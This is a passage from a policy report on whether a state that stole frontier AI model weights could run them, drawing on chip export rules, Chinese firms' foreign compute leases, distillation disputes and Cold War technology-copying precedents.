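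The Bureau of Industry and Security went ahead without the act. Its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), set the licensing threshold at about 760 H100s for foreign data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Linked data centres are counted together. The rule also covers intermediaries that train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator also needs a licence if its data centre takes on such customers after the chips are installed.

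The legal basis for restricting this renting is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had lobbied for the act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The Bureau now says its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The new rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

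### The leases on record

MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers* summarizes a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report on a Chinese company that trained a model in Malaysia. Four engineers flew there from Beijing with 15 hard drives each, carrying 80 terabytes of training data in total. The company had spent more than two months preparing the data and code, and had leased about 300 Nvidia servers, which would contain about 2,400 chips if each server held eight. After its Singapore subsidiary attracted scrutiny, the company switched to using a firm registered in Malaysia with Malaysian directors. The engineers trained the model and carried its weights home.

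Other leases are larger. The *Journal* also reported in 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The *Financial Times* reported that Tencent had access to most of about 15,000 Blackwells in Osaka through a Japanese company, Datasection. The largest lease with a published size is ByteDance's. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those chips are equivalent to about 82,000 H100s, more than 100 times the new licensing threshold. The project cost over $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of all the hardware Aolani had owned before. The committee also said that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia, but did not say how many chips it was using.

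The committee wrote its report to win support for six bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, and based its account of the leases on earlier press reports. Its statement that restrictions on cloud access were "non-existent" predates the November rule. It also repeats a US official's estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The report is good evidence that members of both parties take the leases seriously, but adds little independent evidence of their size.

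Nobody has published a total for how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad. MSPoweruser puts the power capacity of Southeast Asia's data centres at nearly 2,000 megawatts. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would run about 1.4 million H100s if the data centres ran nothing else. Chinese companies must use much less than that.

### Where a thief could put the weights

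These companies were training their own models, and until November most of them had reason to think it was legal. If the authorities object, such a company may lose its lease or pay a penalty. A state running a stolen model abroad would also risk exposing the theft.

A thief who rents chips abroad has to load the stolen weights into the memory of machines in someone else's building. The operator knows who pays the bill, has physical access to the machines and can switch them off. Nvidia's recent chips have a mode that encrypts data travelling to and from the chip and blocks the operator from reading the chip's memory, but the thief would then have to trust the security of an American company's hardware. The host government can demand records or seize the machines. American intelligence agencies and their allies would also find it easier to investigate a commercial data centre in Malaysia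 or Japan than a military site in China. If they found the model, its developer would learn what it had lost and could tighten its security before the thief tried to steal the next one.

How serious these risks are depends on who owns the data centre and where it is.

Small rentals are the hardest to spot. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that customers often share machines, work can move between sites, and an intermediary may hide the real user. A thief could also stay below the licensing threshold. With 750 H100s, it could make about 1,900 attempts a month at AISI's simulated network attack, even on the cautious estimate of the chips needed. An older rule might still apply if a Chinese company were the data centre's main user, but the thief could avoid this by renting from a large provider with many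 customers.

China has little reason to take the risk, however, because 750 H100s are less than 0.05% of what it has at home. Renting a few hundred chips makes more sense for a state with almost none, such as North Korea. A lease on ByteDance's scale would add useful capacity, but it now needs an American licence. The operator must also tell its chip suppliers how it checks its customers, including who owns them. If it refuses, the suppliers must presume that the use is prohibited.

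A Chinese company that owns a data centre through a subsidiary can choose the staff and keep outsiders away from the machines, which removes much of the risk posed by an outside operator. Getting the chips is harder. On May 31, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said that sales of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries needed a licence anywhere outside the United States, and that this had been the rule since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). But for about a year after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, many companies believed they could buy the chips abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips were exported in that time. The guidance let existing data centres keep using their chips and have them serviced.

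The November rule may force some of those data centres to apply for licences. The host government still has jurisdiction over them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would reveal a large site but not which model it was running.

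If China ran a stolen model at a facility in a friendly state, that state's government could refuse American requests to inspect or seize the machines. But many of the governments most likely to refuse, such as those of Russia, Belarus and Iran, are under US arms embargoes and cannot legally buy advanced American chips without a licence. Friendly states with plenty of American chips have more to lose. The United Arab Emirates now needs licences for them too, apart from deals between preapproved companies, and the Bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and export bans. China could supply a friendly state with Huawei chips, but it could run the same chips at home without revealing the theft to another government or giving it a chance to copy the weights.

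A site inside China is therefore better for secrecy than any of these options. Foreign chips could still give a state more capacity than it has at home, but only through large deployments, which are the hardest to hide.

### Ordinary work abroad, the stolen model at home

A state could get much of the benefit of foreign chips without sending the stolen weights abroad. Chinese companies would move ordinary work to foreign data centres, and the government would run the stolen model on the domestic chips that this freed up.

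This division of labour already partly exists. The House Select Committee reports that Chinese companies train their most advanced models abroad on American chips and use domestic chips largely for less demanding inference. This suits a thief, because Huawei's chips run finished models well. If ByteDance's lease in Malaysia freed an equal amount of computing power in China, that would be about 82,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 82,000 to 820,000 copies of a stolen model doing long reasoning. Even the low end is more than twice Anthropic's 30,000 research agents.

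The gain would probably be smaller. ByteDance may be renting chips for work that it could not have done in China at all, in which case the lease frees no chips there. Chinese companies are also short of compute and would want to use any spare chips themselves, so the government would have to requisition them. For a small cyber or weapons programme, the government could take the few hundred chips it needs without moving any work abroad. Moving work abroad matters more for uses that need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, such as large-scale automated AI research.

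In the November rule, the Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products that people see online, as long as they do not include generative models. A company such as ByteDance could therefore file the required notice, run its recommender systems on American chips abroad, and keep its domestic chips for other work. It could also rent chips inside the United States, where the new rule does not apply, and neither option would expose any stolen weights.

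For other kinds of work, the rule has the opposite effect. Companies that lose their foreign leases have to bring the work home, which increases demand for Chinese chips. The rush for Huawei's 950DT after the rule came out was an early sign of this. A government running a stolen model at scale would have to compete with these companies for chips or take chips from them.

### If the checks are weak

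Critics of the controls can argue that customer checks will not stop much of this renting. Nvidia has told customers that it will not supply them if they rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies, so they can still rent out up to half this way. In *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Tom's Hardware doubts that this limit has been effective and reports that B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, turned up in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom.

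The US government has also been slow to act against suspected offenders. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and that US officials suspect it of diverting other chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments and agencies had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would require a licence for exports to the company. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* reports that President Trump thought his commerce secretary might have delayed the decision to avoid a dispute with China.

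Prosecutors also face a deadline. Chinese smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, which is longer than the law allows for bringing a case, according to the senators behind a package of bills in August 2026. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that they want to extend the limit to ten years and let the Bureau hire up to 25 outside specialists. The US and China could also end up bargaining over the rule. China's foreign ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two governments and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

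This evidence makes it likely that Chinese companies will keep a good deal of computing abroad, legally or otherwise. It supports the substitution argument more than the argument that the stolen model would run on foreign chips. Chips are easier to rent from a provider that doesn't ask who its customers are, but the weights would still be exposed to the provider's staff, the host government and foreign intelligence agencies. A company training an ordinary model can accept those risks, but a state that wants to keep its use of a stolen model secret can instead use the two million H100-equivalents it has at home.

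## How Chinese developers with near-frontier models cope with scarce chips

No outsider has observed a state running a stolen American model on scarce chips, but several Chinese developers are in a similar position. They own the weights of near-frontier models and have to serve and improve them with whatever chips they can buy or rent. Their performance is the closest thing to a test of how useful stolen weights would be to such a state.

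### How far behind they are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator of AI models, has made the most careful measurements of the gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) treats the models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

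p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 more points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

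DeepSeek's own results, on tests it chose, put V4-Pro level with American models only two months old. That result depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4-Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems. But it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles, and 44% to 78% on rewriting programs in another language. The makers of the last two tests keep the tasks private, which makes it much harder for developers to train on them.

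The next Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June model from Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, was about as capable overall as the six-month-old GPT-5.2 and matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2's cyber skills and found that it lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

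Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and does not estimate how many months K3 trails American models. K3 completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

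Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranked K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, the best Chinese model on the company's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

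Most of these measurements fall between four and eight months, which fits Lohn's estimate of half a year. They cover only models that evaluators could test, so the gap to American developers' unreleased models is probably larger.

### Rationed access and higher prices

These companies had the weights but not enough chips to serve everyone who wanted their models. In January 2026 a new Z.ai model, GLM-4.7, drew a surge of users to the company's coding assistant. Z.ai cut new daily subscriptions to 20% of the usual number, citing a temporary shortage of computing resources, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. Three weeks later it raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30%, as Li and Cash reported for Reuters. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports several price rises for Z.ai's best models in 2026, despite intense price competition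 in China. The limit on subscriptions is stronger evidence of a shortage than the price rises, which might reflect only the models' popularity.

Part of Z.ai's trouble may be its size. CAISI gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million, and a company that small cannot easily outbid Alibaba or ByteDance for chips, though a state that had stolen a model could outbid them.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it also said that a lack of high-end computing power severely limited how much V4-Pro could process, according to the translation in China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller Flash model, and expected the Pro price to drop sharply once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume in the second half of the year.

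The price dropped much sooner, in May, when DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount permanent. This cut the price of a million output tokens from 24 yuan to 6 (about $0.83). DeepSeek did not confirm whether Huawei's chips had made the cut possible, according to a Reuters report relayed by Digital Pakistan. Software may explain part of it, since engineers were getting much more out of each chip within weeks of the release. DeepSeek may also have accepted losses to win customers. But a company that could not serve its existing users would gain little by attracting more, so the shortage had probably eased by May.

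### Whether China had chips to spare

The best evidence that China had spare chip capacity is Miller's observation at the end of 2024 that rental prices there were low. DeepSeek released R1 a few weeks later, and demand has since grown greatly for reasoning models and coding assistants, which use far more tokens per request than a chatbot. The price of H200 servers has tripled and the wait for Huawei's 950DT is long, which suggests that little spare capacity was left by late 2026.

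Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres in Asia outside China had excess capacity after the November rule on rented chips. This suggests that Chinese customers had been filling them and could not quickly move elsewhere.

Beijing is partly responsible for the shortage. The H200s it reportedly held up in Hong Kong would increase the country's stock by almost a third. If Beijing had felt the shortage as keenly as Z.ai did, it would presumably have let them in. It may care more about building up Huawei, or it may expect the companies to cope.

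### Delays to the next models

The shortage now affects training as well. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times based on unnamed people familiar with the companies, describes delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion weights, and the new American rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

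Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has put out a major release every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all its foreign computing, it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more, which could delay K4 until mid-2027. One of the sources said the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has looked for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs. It also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

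Moonshot can keep selling K3 while K4 is late. A thief in Moonshot's position could also keep using the stolen model, but would have no better one to replace it with.

Some release delays are unrelated to chip shortages. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

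### Distillation as a partial theft

The US government and leading American AI companies say Chinese developers reached their present position partly by distilling American models. In a memorandum of April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to do this. By then Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it raised its count of suspect exchanges to nearly 200 million and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. In November, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress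 rests on abilities extracted from American models.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first count contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune R1. An equal split among the three companies would give each 8 to 21 times that amount, or about one order of magnitude more, though CNAS concludes that each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger.

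How much this material helped is disputed. Moonshot says K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that Chinese officials told their American counterparts at a meeting in Chengdu in July that distillation is a standard technique. The article carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

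CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fierce market would hardly have gone to such trouble to distill American models if it didn't help, but concedes that nobody can measure the gain. A proper test would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Test scores are inconclusive too. Chinese models do best in science and programming, where a distiller can easily collect good answers, but developers with few chips might concentrate on those fields anyway. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at writing exploits. American developers try to block requests for exploits, so a distiller may have few examples to copy.

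The events of late 2026 are better evidence. American developers tightened their defences against distillation, and one of Reuters' sources said this partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5, which was already behind schedule when the chip rule took effect. Another said the defences had slowed Moonshot, which then turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models. Both sources are anonymous, and large models are often late for ordinary reasons. But if losing access to American models' outputs slows these companies down, the outputs must have been useful to them.

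A thief with stolen weights could collect the same material without being cut off, and could also read the full reasoning that American companies hide from customers. But it would have to supply the chips, whereas CNAS notes that distillers generate their data on American infrastructure and save their own compute for other work. If the 200 million exchanges were as long as those in Lambert's estimate, they would total about 2 to 5 trillion tokens. Generating that many with a stolen model would take 10,000 H100s between two days and two months, at 100 to 1,000 tokens per second each. A large Chinese company could manage that, so for this purpose the benefit of having the weights would far outweigh the burden of the extra computing.

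### How a thief's position would differ

Chinese developers can rely on other people's chips to run their models, but a thief could not. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and the American company Cloudflare announced the same day that its customers could use the model on its own service (*Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI*, 2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented H200s, B200s and B300s. The largest American cloud companies offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Chinese developers do not have to serve the requests that Cloudflare or Amazon handles. A state that wanted to keep its theft secret would have to serve every user itself, so its chip shortage would be worse than Z.ai's if it offered the model for mass use.

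For small uses, the comparison instead overstates how much a chip shortage would constrain a thief. Z.ai and DeepSeek ran short because they were serving the public, and a secret programme would have few users. Chinese security agencies have already adopted DeepSeek's models for military modernisation and surveillance, according to CNAS. The Chinese army's psychological warfare unit for Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. The developers' shortages do not seem to have prevented this. Attackers do not need a large stock of chips either. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model in break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker may have paid for the model by the token and owned no AI chips.

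A stolen frontier model would also be about six months ahead of the models in this comparison. That lead can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, as K3's failure to take full control of any target shows, but it may not last long. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's latest published model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

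Chinese developers also design their models to suit the chips they have. DeepSeek, for example, gave V4 compact weights and a small working memory. At the developers' list prices in April, before the discount became permanent, CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper than OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. American developers have had more and better chips and less reason to save memory, so a thief running a stolen American model would probably get fewer answers from each Ascend chip than DeepSeek gets running its own model.

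## Stolen designs and industrial capacity in earlier technology races

Z.ai and Moonshot trained the models they struggle to serve, whereas a thief would start from a rival's work. Several states started this way in the twentieth century, with stolen or captured foreign weapons and machines. Historians have studied what those states still had to build for themselves and how long it took.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

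In 1944 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British bomb team and a Soviet spy, went to work at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, credits him with giving Moscow key information on implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core until it detonates. Other spies contributed too. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, cites a Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic section after the war and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American.

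Soviet scientists knew enough to use this material. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway says that two of them had calculated by 1941, from published physics, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive uranium. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report that put the amount at 25 pounds, or 11 kilograms. The Soviets did nothing with it for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. In early 1945 the Soviet project still employed at most about a thousand people.

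After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project unlimited resources. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, over 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, and at least 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, eight years after the British report reached Moscow and four years after Hiroshima.

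Uranium supply was the greatest worry in those four years. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get uranium, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, tried to keep them from finding any. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany about to pass to Soviet control. Groves also had a uranium plant near Berlin bombed, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But Soviet physicists had already found 100 tons of oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, estimated that this saved a year on their first reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found very large deposits in their zone of Germany.

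Groves's policy was closer to chip controls than any attempt to guard secrets, because it withheld a physical input the rival needed. It failed because uranium turned out to be common once a government looked hard enough for it. Nobody can find advanced chips by prospecting, so the failure is weaker evidence about chip controls than it might seem.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program are fairly consistent. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950, quotes the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who thought Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. If the highest figure is right, the Soviet Union would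 have needed six years after Hiroshima instead of four without its spies.

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project, since Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated all the work themselves. In replies to readers of *Why spy?* (2015), he adds that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is making the material for its core. The spies sent some information on how to do this, but the Soviet Union had to work out most of the processes for itself.

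### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Some of the knowledge the Soviet scientists lacked was not in any document. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe tacit knowledge as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". One example is an experienced machinist's ability to hear that a cutting tool is about to fail. They define explicit knowledge, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as anything that people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy in documents or computer files. A spy can photograph explicit knowledge, but people usually learn tacit knowledge by working with someone who has it.

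Physicists on the Manhattan Project underestimated how much engineering a bomb would take. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if one generation of designers retired without training another, the world would in a sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the inventing.

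*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes American attempts to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. The government had made it in the 1980s but kept few records, and almost all the experts had since left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

In the 1960s, by contrast, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they only had to produce a design. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can run a large construction project among the requirements for a state that wants a bomb.

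### Bombers, computers and centrifuges

The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber about as fast as such copying can be done. Three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and the Soviet Union kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft exactly. Tupolev's engineers took one apart to study it. Their copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. Soviet factories had to learn to make many of the parts, from alloys to electronics. Because the factories rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, the engineers also had to recalculate the strength of the structure. The engines were easier, because a Soviet factory had been building designs by the B-29's engine maker under licence since the 1930s. By the time the Tu-4 entered service, the United States was already flying the much larger B-36.

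Computer designs became outdated faster than bomber designs. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy System/360, a family of computers that IBM had announced in 1964, largely so that they could run IBM's software. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced System/360's successor. Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) describes the same policy in Soviet chipmaking, where the responsible minister ordered exact copies of American chips. Each copy took years to produce reliably, and by then American companies were putting many more transistors on a chip.

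The Soviet computer programme, unlike the bomb and the bomber, allows a comparison between copying finished software and building hardware. Soviet engineers could copy IBM's software onto tape and adapt it, and it worked on Soviet machines. The machines came late and worked less well.

The third case is the centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan bought many of the parts in Europe and had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb about ten years later.

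Khan's network then sold the technology to others. Iran received designs and sample parts in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006. Libya bought a lot of equipment but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. The three countries started from closely related designs, but the fastest needed ten years and Libya never succeeded. Much of the difference came from their engineers and their access to foreign suppliers, though sanctions, war and political decisions also slowed Iran.

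### China's stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying weapons has become harder. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and the components have to work together. A state that wants to copy such a weapon first needs laboratories, test facilities and skilled workers, which they call absorptive capacity. It also needs knowledge that is spread across thousands of people at the company that made the original.

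In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every other one obsolete. Germany had been building warships for only a little over a decade, but it matched the new design within three to five years, partly because its steel and chemical companies could apply what they already knew to armour and shells.

China had much more help with stealth fighters. Gilli and Gilli report that in 2007, 2009 and 2011 Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. It began work on its own fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017, taking about as long as the United States had with the F-22. Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 in stealth and probably in software.

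The engines were the worst problem. China spent about $22 billion developing engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but one exploded in a ground test in 2015, and early J-20s flew with underpowered Russian engines. Owning a good engine did not solve the problem. China bought the CFM-56, a Western airliner engine, in the 1980s. According to Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020), it may have been the starting point for a Chinese fighter engine, the WS-10, whose early versions fell well short of their goals. Gilli and Gilli give an American example, the F-22. In 2017, six years after production ended, the US Air Force found that restarting it would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what it paid for the whole fleet.

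Robert Farley, another political scientist, replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He asked whether Germany had succeeded because a battleship was an easy kind of innovation to copy. He also pointed out that export controls and intellectual property law deny countries such as China parts of the industrial base they would need, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which states acquire technology from willing sellers. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). They agreed that some kinds of innovation are harder to copy, but thought that the growth in complexity over 150 years mattered far more.

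The disagreement matters for chips because, if Farley is right, export controls caused part of the difficulty that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity. Their comparison of Germany and China cannot separate the two causes, because Germany faced both simpler technology and far looser controls.

Their pessimism about China has also proved only partly right. Copying had served China well overall even before the J-20 had Chinese engines. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, though it agrees that advanced technology is hard to copy. An opinion piece in the National Security Journal says the J-20 now flies with a powerful Chinese engine, the WS-15. In Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force researcher describes a rapid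 Chinese programme to field stealth aircraft, though he thinks Chinese analysts misunderstand how the United States uses its own. China fielded its stealth fighters about twelve years after the United States, and stolen designs do not seem to have sped up the work much.

### Why weights are not a design

Most of the delay in these cases came from turning drawings or a captured example into working machines. The Soviet Union had three B-29s in 1944 but did not fly its own copy until 1947. A thief who has model weights can skip that manufacturing step, because the file is already the finished model, and making a thousand copies costs only the storage.

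Tacit knowledge also protects weights much less than it protects a fighter jet. The developer's engineers relied heavily on unwritten judgement to choose the training data and decide which runs to stop, but the weights already contain the result. Someone who only wants to run the model does not need that judgement, just as a pilot does not need to know how to build an engine. Getting the model to run efficiently still requires some skill, but this takes a thief weeks or months, while Pakistan's centrifuges took a decade.

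Tacit knowledge matters more to a thief who wants to build a successor. In the ChinaTalk interview, Miller was unsure whether better AI methods are like recipes that anyone can follow or depend on skill that outsiders cannot easily pick up. Heim thought tacit knowledge might matter less in AI than in chipmaking because AI is a much younger field. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier while American companies published little about their methods, which supports Heim's view. In Gilli and Gilli's terms, China already has the absorptive capacity for AI models that it lacked for stealth fighters in the late 1990s.

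Lohn expects tacit knowledge to become easier to steal in any industry. Companies that want AI agents to do their work have to write down how it is done, so they are recording knowledge that only their engineers used to have. AI developers use agents more heavily than almost anyone, and their agents' logs may contain much of what a rival would need to know about training.

### Why chips still are

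The older cases do apply fully to the chips themselves. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Lohn told the congressional commission that building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and that keeping it running takes decades of experience. Heim made the same point about thefts from ASML. Technicians at a semiconductor company show new staff how to use the machines, and the staff refine the process over many test runs.

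The nearest precedent for stealing weights under export controls is probably the Soviet effort to build quieter submarine propellers. Gilli and Gilli recount that an American spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made very quiet propellers. Making them required computer-controlled milling machines more precise than any the Soviets had, so the information alone was of little use. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union suitable equipment in breach of Western export rules. Analysts still dispute how much this helped, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. Once Moscow had the stolen secret, it had a reason to evade the controls on the machines, and Beijing would have a similar reason to smuggle chips if it stole weights.

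Weight theft differs from this case in one way that favours the thief. Soviet industry could not make propellers of that quality without the foreign machines, but China already has chips, some of them made domestically, that run frontier models.

### Which precedent comes closest

Stealing a model's weights is least like stealing a design when a state wants to use the model as it is. Klaus Fuchs's information saved the Soviet atomic bomb program at most two years, because nearly all the work lay in mines and factories, whereas a state that steals weights avoids all of the training. The comparison is better for a state that wants to build the next model, because it would still have to do most of the work itself.

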